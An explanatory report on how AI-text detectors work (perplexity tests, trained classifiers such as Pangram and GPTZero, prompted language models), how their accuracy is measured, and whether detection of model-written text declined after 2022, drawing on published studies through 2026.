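# AI-Text Detectors in Online Communities and the Fall in Accuracy After 2022

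## How do AI-text detectors work, and how is their accuracy measured?

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of text. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Researchers were building detectors for the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in 2019. Schools, publishers, employers and online communities now use detectors. One argument against relying on them is that they became much less accurate after 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Assessing that argument requires knowing which detectors it concerns and what "accurate" means, because detectors work in different ways and can either mistake human writing for AI writing or mistake AI writing for human writing.

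A volunteer moderator on a programming forum might notice a suspiciously smooth answer from a user who joined the day before and has posted six long answers that morning. The moderator pastes the latest one into a detector, which returns "87% AI". Deleting the answer and suspending the account would punish an honest contributor if the user wrote it, but if a chatbot wrote it and it stays up, readers may follow advice that nobody checked. How much weight the score deserves depends on how the detector calculates it, and on how often the detector flags human writing or misses AI text.

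AI-text detectors have three main designs. Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Trained classifiers learn from many examples labelled human or AI. Prompted models are general-purpose language models asked whether a text is AI-written. All three work from the finished text alone, unlike watermarking, which requires the generator (the model that produces the text) to add a hidden pattern as it writes.

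### Statistical detectors

Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The simplest statistical detector runs a text through a model, looks up the probability of each word that actually appears, and averages. Generators tend to pick words that models rate as likely, and people stray from them more often, so high predictability counts as evidence of a machine. The usual measure is perplexity:

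perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L] )

Here L is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i after processing the words before it. (Real models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

In an invented example, a post begins "Thanks for the quick reply", and the model gives the five words probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −8.05. Dividing by five and dropping the minus sign gives 1.61, and exp(1.61) gives a perplexity of 5. This means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely words. If "sandwich", with a probability of 0.0002, replaces "reply", the perplexity rises to about 20, and the sentence looks much more human because of one unlikely word.

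An odd topic can also raise the perplexity of a whole passage. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a perplexity well above the average for both human and machine text. A plain perplexity test would have classified it as human because the test has no access to the prompt that made those words likely. Perplexity tests can make the opposite mistake with famous human texts, classifying them as machine-written. Emi and Spero (2024) point out in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that these tests fail on the Declaration of Independence because language models have trained on it and can predict every word.

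Two later methods use a comparison instead of the raw number. DetectGPT (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) makes many slightly reworded copies of a passage and checks whether rewording lowers its probability, a measure of the probability's "curvature" around the passage. Rewording tends to lower the probability of a model's own text, but does so much less consistently for human text. Binoculars (Hans and colleagues) divides the text's perplexity by a baseline that measures how well two similar models' predictions agree on the same text. A strange topic raises both numbers, so its effect largely cancels out. Binoculars labels anything with a ratio under 0.901 as AI, so it correctly labeled the capybara passage, which scored 0.73.

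The choice of statistic can greatly affect how often a detector flags human writing as AI. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native English speakers between 2018 and 2022. Four detectors based on raw token statistics flagged between 99.8% and 100% of the manuscripts as AI. Fast-DetectGPT, a faster descendant of DetectGPT, flagged 25%, and Binoculars flagged almost none. Park and colleagues ran every detector at its default settings, so the rates near 100% probably reflect badly placed cut-offs as well as a weak signal.

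### Trained classifiers

Pangram and GPTZero, two of the leading commercial detectors, are trained classifiers. The developer collects texts known to come from people, generates AI texts, labels both, and adjusts a neural network until its output matches the labels. The developer doesn't specify which features distinguish the two kinds of text, so what the network learns depends on the choice of examples. If all the human examples were restaurant reviews and all the AI examples were essays, it would learn to tell reviews from essays.

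Emi and Spero, who work at Pangram's developer, guarded against this by pairing each human document in the training set with a "mirror", a text written by a language model on the same topic and of about the same length. For example, a person's five-star review of a café would be paired with an AI-written five-star review of the same café. The human documents came from a pool of about 28 million dating from 2021 or earlier, so little AI text could have been mislabeled as human. Emi and Spero also removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay", since a network will readily learn to spot those and little else.

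Adding more examples of this kind stopped improving performance at around 40,000 per type of text, with accuracy still below 98%, apparently because most of the examples were too easy for the network to learn anything more from them. So Emi and Spero turned to hard-negative mining. They ran the partly trained classifier over the large pool of human texts and picked out ones it wrongly flagged as AI. A language model then wrote a mirror of each, and they added both versions to the training set and trained the classifier again, repeating the cycle for as long as the results improved. On human texts kept out of training, the share wrongly flagged fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. It fell from 2.52% to 0.009% for question-and-answer text and from 5.34% to 0.05% for Wikipedia.

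Those figures come from a vendor that tested its classifier on the same kinds of text it was trained on. A classifier can do far worse on text unlike its training examples. In a test by Park and colleagues, the older RoBERTa detector, which was trained on GPT-2 output, flagged 93% of the pre-ChatGPT manuscripts.

A score of "50% AI" could mean that AI wrote half of the text, or that there is a 50% chance that AI wrote all of it. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe this ambiguity in *GPTZero*, the paper on their company's detector. The moderator's 87% is ambiguous in the same way. GPTZero's detector reports separate probabilities for human, AI and mixed text, along with a score for each sentence. The company also lets users dispute results, and looks for clusters of disputes to decide what training data to gather next.

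### Prompted models

The third design prompts a general-purpose model, so it needs no special software. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 15 such models a short instruction to determine whether a large language model or a human produced a text, and to explain the decision in detail. Each model had to return an "answer" of "human" or "machine" and an "explanation". GPT-5.5 returned "machine" for a paragraph about the ideal gas law that it had generated itself. Its explanation cited the paragraph's polish, even structure and lack of personal perspective, but included the caveat that a human could have written it.

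*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used a longer prompt, with separate questions about who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. The model first lists numbered features of the text, giving for each an exact quotation, whether it suggests AI or human work, and how strongly. It then gives its reasoning, the deciding factors, and two estimates from 0 to 1 of the share that AI produced, one for the ideas and one for the prose. An estimate of 0.5 or more counts as AI. Asking for observations before the verdict raised accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol gained more than ten percentage points on one task, judging whose ideas lay behind AI-written prose.

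Prompting a language model to detect AI text has become much more accurate. In tests by Desai and colleagues, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged prose correctly 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, while Claude Fable 5.2, from late 2026, reached 94%. Researchers had long dismissed the method, and they were right about the models of the time.

A model's explanation of its verdict is weak evidence, though it appeals to moderators who have to justify a decision. Yuan and colleagues found that models cited the same feature for opposite verdicts. Explanations from Mixtral, an early model, mentioned coherence in 83% of cases where it caught AI text and in 86% of cases where it missed it. They also caution that an explanation may justify the verdict after the fact without showing what produced it.

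### The threshold and the two kinds of error

Most detectors end with a score, and somebody has to decide which scores count as a flag. That cut-off is the threshold. Once it is fixed, two numbers describe how the detector performs. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. Recall is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and the AI texts it misses are false negatives. In the notation of Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, with s for the score and τ for the threshold:

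false positive rate = Pr(s ≥ τ | human-written)

recall = Pr(s ≥ τ | AI-written)

Raising τ lowers each of these two numbers or leaves it unchanged. The following table shows invented results for one detector on 100 human texts and 100 AI texts.

| Threshold | Human texts flagged | AI texts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20 | 98 | 89% |
| 0.50 | 8 | 92 | 92% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 80 | 89% |
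| 0.95 | 0 | 55 | 77.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.80 wrongly flags 18 fewer human authors but misses 18 more AI texts. Only a better detector can reduce both errors at once. The choice of threshold depends on how harmful each error is. Jabarian and Imas propose starting with a cap, such as a false positive rate of at most 0.5%, and setting the threshold to meet it.

A threshold that suits one tool may be useless for another. For each of four detectors in each of six genres, Jabarian and Imas found the threshold that gave the widest gap between recall and the false positive rate. For RoBERTa it was above 0.96 in every genre, so a score of 0.87 would have counted as human. For the commercial detector Originality.ai it was never above 0.73, so the same score would have counted as AI. Pangram's best threshold ranged from 0.002 on restaurant reviews to 1.0 on novels, but its average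 scores for human and AI text were so far apart that many other thresholds would probably have done about as well. Still, the moderator cannot read "87% AI" as an 87% chance that AI wrote the post.

Researchers often compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means that every AI text scored higher than every human text. On fake news articles generated by the language model GPT-NeoX, for instance, Mitchell and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.95 for DetectGPT and 0.81 for the best earlier method of its type.

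A detector with a high AUROC can still flag too many human texts to be useful to a moderator. For example, a detector that scores 5% of human texts above every AI text and the other 95% below every AI text has an AUROC of 0.95. But any threshold low enough to catch even one AI text also flags that 5% of human texts, so if the community tolerates a false positive rate of only 1%, the detector catches no AI texts. Hans and colleagues found that AUROC was often uncorrelated with recall once the false positive rate had to stay below 1%. They argue for reporting recall at a fixed, very low false positive rate, and use 0.01%, while Emi and Spero use 1%.

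### Why "accuracy" alone misleads

Accuracy is the share of all texts that a detector labels correctly, so it combines the two kinds of error. In the table above, the thresholds 0.30 and 0.80 both give 89% accuracy, although 0.30 flags ten times as many human authors. An advertised accuracy of 85% means that 15% of the verdicts in some test were wrong, but a moderator can't tell from it how many of those errors were human authors wrongly flagged.

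Accuracy also depends on the share of AI-written texts in the test. A tool that labels everything human scores 50% on a balanced test, which is half human and half AI text. In a community where 2.5% of posts are AI-written, the same tool scores 97.5% while detecting none of them. In the balanced tests by Yuan and colleagues, the 2024 model Qwen2.5-72B labeled nearly everything human and averaged 48.5% accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged texts that are AI-written), was 2.5%.

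Changing the mix of human and AI texts can even reverse a ranking of detectors. The models from 2023 and early 2024 in that study wrongly flagged 13% of human texts and missed more than 80% of AI texts. The 2024–25 models wrongly flagged 36.5% and missed between 40% and 48%. On the balanced tests, the later group was more accurate, at 60.5% against 52%. With the same error rates on a forum where 2.5% of posts are AI-written, the earlier group would be more accurate, at roughly 85% against 63%. A tool that flags nothing would be more accurate than either, at 97.5%. Vendors' accuracy claims are even harder to interpret because, as Jabarian and Imas complain, they often rest on private data and a single threshold.

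All of these measures depend on a definition of AI-written text, and testers don't agree on one. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, collected definitions from the research literature and found no consistent one; the broadest covers any text that a machine has produced, modified or extended. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, including one set in which the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing. Flagging a forum post because a chatbot fixed its grammar could therefore be a correct detection under one definition and a false positive under the other. For that reason, Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on such texts.

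## Did detectors get worse at recognising GPT text after 2022?

Three published results can't establish whether detector accuracy fell after 2022, or by how much, even though together they look like a collapse. They come from different detectors and different texts, with different rules for what counts as a flag. In 2019 a detector recognised about 95% of GPT-2's output. In January 2023 its successor caught only 26% of AI text, and that spring none of the 14 tools in an independent test labeled even 80% of the documents correctly.

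"Detectors got worse" can also mean three things. A detector built for older models may fail on newer ones, text from newer models may be harder for any detector to recognise, or the best detection available may have declined. There is good evidence that old detectors fail on newer text, and some evidence that newer text is a little harder to recognise in general. The evidence goes against a decline in the best detection available.

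### The figures from 2019 and 2023

In November 2019 OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. It had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of that model's text, but OpenAI didn't consider this accurate enough for standalone use. The test was also favourable, because the text came from the one generator the detector had trained on. Microsoft's *roberta-base-openai-detector*, a catalogue page for one version of the detector, says OpenAI made it by training an existing language model, RoBERTa, on the output of the same GPT-2 model.

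In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT became public, OpenAI released a new classifier for detecting AI-written text. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) gives results for a "challenge set" of English texts. The classifier labeled 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones "likely AI-written." OpenAI withdrew it on July 20, citing its low accuracy.

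Part of the gap between 95% and 26% probably comes from the new classifier's threshold. OpenAI set it high to limit false positives, so a text got the "likely" label only if the classifier gave it a very high score. The new classifier also had a broader task, because it was meant to detect text from many companies' models. OpenAI described this classifier, the one with the 26% figure, as significantly more reliable than the 2019 detector on text from recent systems.

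The independent test came from university researchers. Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, ran 54 documents through 14 tools. Nine people each supplied six documents: a text of their own in English, a human text machine-translated into English, two texts by ChatGPT, a ChatGPT text reworded by hand, and a ChatGPT text that had gone through the paraphrasing tool Quillbot. Turnitin, a system that many universities use, came first with 76% correct. (Under a scoring scheme with partial credit for hesitant answers, it reached 81%.)

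A third of the documents were AI text that had been edited by hand or paraphrased, which lowered the tools' scores. On average, the tools recognised about two-thirds of the unaltered ChatGPT texts, but 30% of the hand-edited ones and 15% of the paraphrased ones. Without the altered texts, Turnitin would have been right on 35 of 36 documents.

The 2019 GPT-2 detector came third out of the 14 tools, well ahead of OpenAI's 2023 classifier.

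| Texts flagged as AI | 2019 GPT-2 detector | 2023 OpenAI classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered ChatGPT texts (18) | 17 | 9 |
| Edited or paraphrased ChatGPT texts (18) | 6 | 3 |
| Human texts, half of them machine-translated (18) | 2 | 0 |

The older detector caught more AI text but also flagged two human texts, both translations. A lower threshold would produce the same pattern. The 2023 classifier also had a weaker label, "possibly AI-generated". If that label counted as a flag, the classifier would have caught 13 of the unaltered texts instead of 9, still without flagging any human text.

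With 18 texts in each group, none of these numbers is precise. In an earlier test that Weber-Wulff and colleagues describe, the GPT-2 detector did less well, giving a high AI score to 33 of 50 scientific abstracts by ChatGPT. That is still far from useless, especially as OpenAI had never trained the detector on anything like ChatGPT. These tests of the GPT-2 detector don't show a sudden collapse when ChatGPT appeared.

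### Old detectors on newer text

OpenAI's GPT-2 detector did fail later. *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 detectors on text from 29 versions of seven model families. For each version, it compared 150 AI texts with 150 human texts in each of five genres (news, stories, biomedical answers, social media posts and peer reviews). On AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, the two sizes of the GPT-2 detector scored 0.66 and 0.67 on a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.55 and 0.58 on GPT-4o mini, and only 0.51 on GPT-4 Turbo. When Yu and colleagues regenerated all the AI texts, the scores changed by less than 0.005.

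This is much better evidence of a fall than the figures from 2019 and 2023, because the detector and the genres stayed the same while the generator changed. The scores on GPT-3.5 Turbo are already lower than 17 out of 18 would suggest, possibly because most of the prompts asked for only 50 to 150 words and many had the model continue or reword something a person had written. The ChatGPT texts in the 2023 test were at least 2,000 characters long.

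Newer detectors also lost accuracy, but unevenly. The table gives the average AUROC over the five genres for Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical detector, and RADAR, a trained classifier designed to withstand paraphrasing.

| Generator, earlier and later version | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 and April 2024 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.83 → 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, May and November 2024 | 0.80 → 0.73 | 0.79 → 0.75 |
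| Claude Sonnet, February and October 2024 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.80 → 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku, March and October 2024 | 0.91 → 0.65 | 0.84 → 0.82 |
| Llama 70B, versions 3.1 and 3.3 | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Qwen 7B, versions 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.73 |

Fast-DetectGPT fell by about 25 points on Claude Haiku, the largest drop among these updates. Its AUROC on social media posts from the newer Haiku was 0.39, so it tended to rate the AI posts as more human than the human posts. RADAR's performance barely changed between the same two models. With GPT-4, RADAR lost seven points and Fast-DetectGPT lost one. Both detectors did slightly better on the newer Qwen. A new release can therefore make one detector much worse while barely affecting another, and a result for Claude Haiku is a poor guide to how detection of GPT text changed.

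### Why a detector falls behind

This problem is generally called distribution shift, a difference between the texts a detector was built on and the texts it is now used on. Text from a new generator may lack the features that a classifier learned from its training examples, and the classifier's score may not reflect this. OpenAI cautioned that its classifier was sometimes "extremely confident in a wrong prediction" on text very unlike its training data. Human writing can also differ from the training data, which may explain the GPT-2 detector's 93% false positive rate on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers.

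Generators have changed a great deal since 2019. GPT-2 only continued the text it received, but developers train chatbots further to follow instructions. This step, called instruction tuning, changes the chatbots' vocabulary, tone and the way they organise an answer. The text also depends on sampling, the method of choosing each word. At a low "temperature" setting a program nearly always picks the most likely next word, and at a higher one it picks unlikely words more often, which makes the text less predictable. Yuan and colleagues list unfamiliar generators, sampling settings and prompt styles among the things that often make detectors less reliable.

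A statistical detector uses a language model, called the scoring model, to measure how predictable a text is. It has no labelled examples to go out of date, but its signal weakens if the scoring model's predictions are unlike those of the model that generated the text. Yu and colleagues used scoring models from 2021, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, to judge text from 2023 and 2024.

One of their results shows that this mismatch can matter even when the generator's writing hasn't improved. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.95 on text from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, but 0.61 on text from a Llama model pruned to 1.3 billion parameters. Pruning removes parts of a network so that it takes less computation to run, and it generally makes the model less capable. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues used a pruned model instead of the full-size Llama 2 as the scoring model, and Fast-DetectGPT's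 average AUROC on text from pruned models rose from 0.68 to 0.89.

Even when human and AI texts remain easy to tell apart, a fixed threshold can make a detector fail. Suppose a detector flags every post with a perplexity below 10, and these are its measurements for five posts from each source:

| Author of the posts | Perplexity (invented) | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 of 5 |
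| Newer model | 9, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 1 of 5 |
| People | 16, 19, 22, 25, 30 | 0 of 5 |

Recall drops from 100% to 20%, but every AI post still scores below every human one, so the AUROC remains 1. Moving the threshold to 15 would fix the detector completely. If the newer model's posts had scored between 16 and 30, no threshold would have worked, and the detector would have needed a different scoring model or new training data. Yu and colleagues found this more serious kind of failure, because they measured falls in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

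Distribution shift can also make a modern detector worse on old text. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on their collection of English and Russian text from 38 models, most of them much newer than GPT-2. They then tested the detectors on two older benchmarks in which a person begins a text and a model finishes it. The better detector found where the model took over, to within one sentence, 58% of the time on the benchmark with ChatGPT text, but 39% of the time on the one dominated by GPT-2 and another early model. Detectors trained on the benchmarks themselves scored about 80% on both, so the new detector did worse on the early text because that text was unlike its training data, not because it was harder.

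If mismatch is the problem, training a detector on a new model's text should help. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, tested this on GPT models from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Each model wrote 400 essays on two questions from the GRE, an American admission test for graduate school. Hao trained a separate detector for each model on 300 of its essays and 100 by people. He then tested every detector on the remaining essays from every model and 100 more by people. The detectors used only the perplexity of each essay and of its sentences, measured by GPT-2.

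Each detector did very well on essays from the model it was trained on. The detectors for GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o3-mini also worked on essays from the other models in that group, with AUROCs above 0.8 and often above 0.9, but they generally did poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5. The detectors for o4-mini and GPT-5 worked on essays from both of those models but did poorly on the rest. A detector trained on essays from all the models recognised each model's essays very well.

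GPT-5's essays differed from human writing in a different way than GPT-4's did, but a detector could still identify them from a 2019 model's predictions once it had seen examples. The test conditions were favourable, though. The essays were about 500 words long and answered the same two questions that the detectors had trained on, whereas forum posts aren't limited to a fixed list of questions.

In less controlled conditions, retraining has helped by varying amounts. Yu and colleagues added text from the first version of GPT-4 to the training data of a detector called Text Fluoroscopy, which raised its AUROC on the November 2023 version from 0.81 to 0.86. Adding text from the first version of GPT-4o raised its AUROC on the November 2024 version only from 0.79 to 0.80.

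Training a detector on text from a variety of models may reduce the need to retrain it for every release. Tolstykh and colleagues removed one family of models at a time (Mistral, DeepSeek or Llama) from their training data. The resulting detectors recognised a model from the missing family almost as well as before, with the F1 score falling by at most about one point. But the remaining training data included many models from the same period, so this doesn't show that a detector can recognise text from generators released years later.

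### Is text from newer models harder to recognise?

Retraining can make a detector work again on new text, even if that text is still harder to recognise than old text. Finding out whether newer text is harder to recognise in general requires running many detectors on text from older and newer models in the same test.

Tolstykh and colleagues tested whether detection varied with a generator's release date, using two detectors that mark the AI-written passages in texts of mixed authorship. One detector's F1 score rose by 0.11 for each year that a generator was newer, and the other showed no significant trend. Tolstykh and colleagues warn against concluding that newer models are as easy to detect as older ones, or easier, because the detectors may have done best on the models they had trained on most. The oldest generators in the test were small open models that hardly appeared in the training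 data, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were well represented there. The test also had very little text from older generators, with 4,539 of the 4,716 texts coming from leading commercial models and only 32 from small ones.

Yuan and colleagues' September 2026 study avoids this imbalance. Its 15 general-purpose models fall into three groups by age: two from 2023 and early 2024, five from 2024–25, and eight from 2026. Yuan and colleagues reused 1,000 human texts from a public benchmark and the matching prompts from an earlier study, which usually asked for 150 to 300 words. Every model answered all 1,000 prompts in plain prose, without headings or lists that might identify the text as AI-written. Every model then judged all 15,000 AI texts and the 1,000 human ones. Of the 240,000 judgments, 233,428 were usable.

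Three GPT generators in the study span about three years. The table shows the average accuracy of all 15 detectors on each generator, calculated from the published results, and the accuracy of three individual detectors.

| Text written by | Average of 15 detectors | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1% | 76.6% | 93.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 73.4% | 89.9% | 99.8% |
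| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 99.7% |

Average accuracy fell by less than four points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5, which slightly understates the change. The human texts are the same in every row, so the whole fall comes from missed AI texts, which make up half of each test. The average detector missed about eight more AI texts in every hundred, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed about 27 more. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best detector overall, was almost perfect on all three GPT models.

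The pattern is similar across all the generators. The 2026 detectors missed 7.2% of texts from the oldest models, 6.1% from the middle group and 13.4% from the 2026 models. So text from newer models seems harder for most prompted detectors to recognise, even recent ones. But difficulty also varies among models of the same age. Averaged over all detectors, accuracy was 75.3% on text from GPT-5.5 and 72.8% on text from Claude Opus 4.7, another 2026 model and the hardest of the 15 to detect.

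Yuan and colleagues found no general advantage in using the suspected model itself as the detector. Four of the 15 models were significantly better at recognising their own text than text from other models of the same generation, and three were significantly worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of those three, and its 94.2% accuracy on its own text was its lowest on any generator.

### Has detection as a whole declined?

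In the same study, the age of the detector mattered about ten times as much as the age of the generator. These are the average accuracies:

| Detectors from | Text from 2023–early 2024 models | Text from 2024–25 models | Text from 2026 models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 51.5% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 52.0% |
| 2024–25 | 61.8% | 61.9% | 57.7% | 60.5% |
| 2026 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 91.5% | 93.7% |

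Each group of detectors was at most about four points less accurate on the newest text than on the oldest, and the oldest group, which was close to guessing throughout, lost no accuracy. The newest detectors were about 40 points more accurate than the oldest. They were also far more accurate on the newest text than the 2024–25 detectors were on text from their own time. The newest detectors wrongly flagged 3.6% of the human texts, compared with 36.5% for the 2024–25 models, so their gains didn't come from flagging more text of every kind.

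That false positive rate may be too low. The human texts came from a public benchmark, and the 2026 models may have been trained on some of them, which could make those texts easier to recognise as human. That wouldn't explain the improvement on AI text, which Yuan and colleagues generated for the study.

The rise from 52% to 93.7% also describes only prompted models, which barely worked at first. A forum using a detector in 2023 would more likely have had a statistical detector or a trained classifier, and the GPT-2 detector had already reached about 95% on GPT-2 text in 2019. The study shows that at least one method now works well on text from 2026 models, which is hard to reconcile with an overall decline, but it doesn't show that detection in general has improved by 40 points.

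For the other two designs, the answer depends heavily on the tool. Tolstykh and colleagues trained a classifier on part of their collection and tested it on the rest. It averaged 98.5% accuracy and detected 97.9% of the AI texts at a false positive rate of 1%. On the English part of the same test, Fast-DetectGPT was right 69% of the time and Binoculars 60%, both at their default thresholds. About 60% of the collection is AI text, so labelling every text as AI would have done roughly as well as Binoculars. DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.95 on fake news from GPT-NeoX in 2023, but 0.61 on the English texts.

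The three statistical detectors did so poorly that detection could seem to have collapsed, while the trained classifier did so well that the problem could seem nearly solved. But the classifier had an advantage because it had trained on texts from the same collection. When Tolstykh and colleagues tested it on MAGE, a 2023 benchmark that it had not trained on, its AUROC was 0.79, while classifiers trained on MAGE reached 0.99. Even a recent detector could show a similar drop on a forum whose posts look little like its training data.

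## How well do current detectors recognise text from current models?

The best current detectors are very accurate on long English texts written entirely by a model. In a December 2026 test, the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of such texts, and between them they flagged one human document out of 9,687. Free tools do much worse. Results change a great deal once someone has edited or disguised the AI text, and most of the evidence on false positives comes from human writing from before ChatGPT.

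### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago compared the leading commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector (RoBERTa). They tested each detector on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI-written counterparts. About half of the human passages were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of similar length.

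These are the error rates when a score of 0.5 or more counts as a flag. The last column gives the range across the four generators.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed few AI texts only because it flagged nearly everything. Originality.ai did worst on text by Claude Opus 4, but most of those misses were due to its threshold. When Jabarian and Imas gave each tool its own best threshold in each genre, Originality.ai missed at most 4.5% of any model's texts in any genre and flagged at most 2.2% of human texts. With thresholds chosen the same way, Pangram missed at most 2% and flagged at most 0.8%, while GPTZero missed at most 7% and flagged at most 2.4%. RoBERTa still flagged between 31% and 78% of human texts, depending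 on the genre.

Those thresholds make all four tools look more accurate than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose them using the same passages they then scored. A moderator could do this only with a large set of posts of known authorship. The figures in the table are closer to what a new user would get.

About 8% of the passages had fewer than 50 words. Of the human-written ones, Pangram flagged at most 2.5% in any genre and GPTZero at most 3.3%. Misses were more common. Judging by the percentages, there were only nine short news passages by Claude Opus 4, of which Pangram missed two (22%) and GPTZero four (44%). In the other genres, Pangram missed at most 7% and GPTZero at most 20%. Jabarian and Imas left Originality.ai out of this comparison because it rejected some of the passages as too short.

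They also ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text so that detectors will score it as human. Pangram still missed no more than 5% in any genre, while Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21% and GPTZero between 26% and 77%. So two tools that did almost equally well on plain AI text differed widely on humanized text.

These results cover detectors and generators from mid-2025. Jabarian and Imas didn't expect their results to last, and recommended regular public audits. GPTZero complains on its benchmarking page that researchers often test a detector without saying which version they used, so readers take an old result for a current one. The company has an obvious interest in that argument, but the version does matter. When Pangram released version 3.3 of its detector, it acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had passed as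 human in the preceding weeks. So even a good commercial detector can fall behind for a few weeks after a major model release.

A more recent test suggests that detectors still recognise most text from current models. In August 2026 the research group Epoch AI ran Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero and Originality.ai on text by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the detectors missed at most 0.7% of the text that the models wrote from simple prompts, but up to a fifth when the models imitated a particular author's style. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human texts, and Originality.ai flagged 19 of 495.

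### General-purpose models as detectors

Desai and colleagues ran the December 2026 test to find out whether a general-purpose model with a good prompt could match a trained detector. They tested ten models on documents from 24 public datasets, including peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and academic writing. Their main results cover the 36,427 documents for which every model gave an answer. They also tested 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, on a sample of 860 documents.

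The table shows how often some of these models judged the prose correctly in the smaller sample. The last column covers texts for which a person had the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the prose. The correct answer for these texts is "AI".

| Detector | Fully human | Fully AI | Human ideas, AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 98.6% | 79.6% |
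| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100% | 96.5% | not scored |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 98.7% | 95.1% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6% | 89.5% | 53.4% |

GPT-5.2, from 2025, averaged 75% on prose, about halfway between GPT-4o's 55% and Fable 5.2's 94%. Most of Fable 5.2's errors are on human drafts that a model has reworked, some of them only lightly. The 94% includes the last column, so it understates Fable 5.2's accuracy on text written entirely by a human or entirely by a model.

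In the full collection, Pangram 4.1 wrongly flagged none of the 9,687 English documents that people had certainly written, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Even with no errors in a sample of that size, the true false positive rate on similar texts could be as high as about 1 in 3,200. Desai and colleagues left out documents of doubtful origin, such as old web pages to which someone had later attached an AI-written summary. This was necessary for a fair count, but it limits the result to clean text, and forum posts often mix quotations, links and pasted material.

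The models may have memorised the answers to these public datasets during training, so Desai and colleagues ran several checks. On 200 stories that appeared after the detectors' training ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the fiction in the main collection. They also changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, in case the models were relying on old dates. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, this changed at most four of the 190 verdicts on prose, no more than running the same prompt twice did.

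The results on news articles are harder to interpret because nobody knew for certain who had written them. Desai and colleagues took 1,000 articles published after all the models had been released, and could only compare the models' classifications with Pangram's. The two agreed on 93–98% of the articles. The general-purpose models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram labelled human, and even the lower figure is about fifty times Gemini 4 Carbon's rate on the older documents. Some of the flagged articles may be AI text that Pangram missed, and others may be false positives of a kind that tests on older documents don't reveal. Agreement between two detectors can't establish who wrote an article, since both could be making the same mistake.

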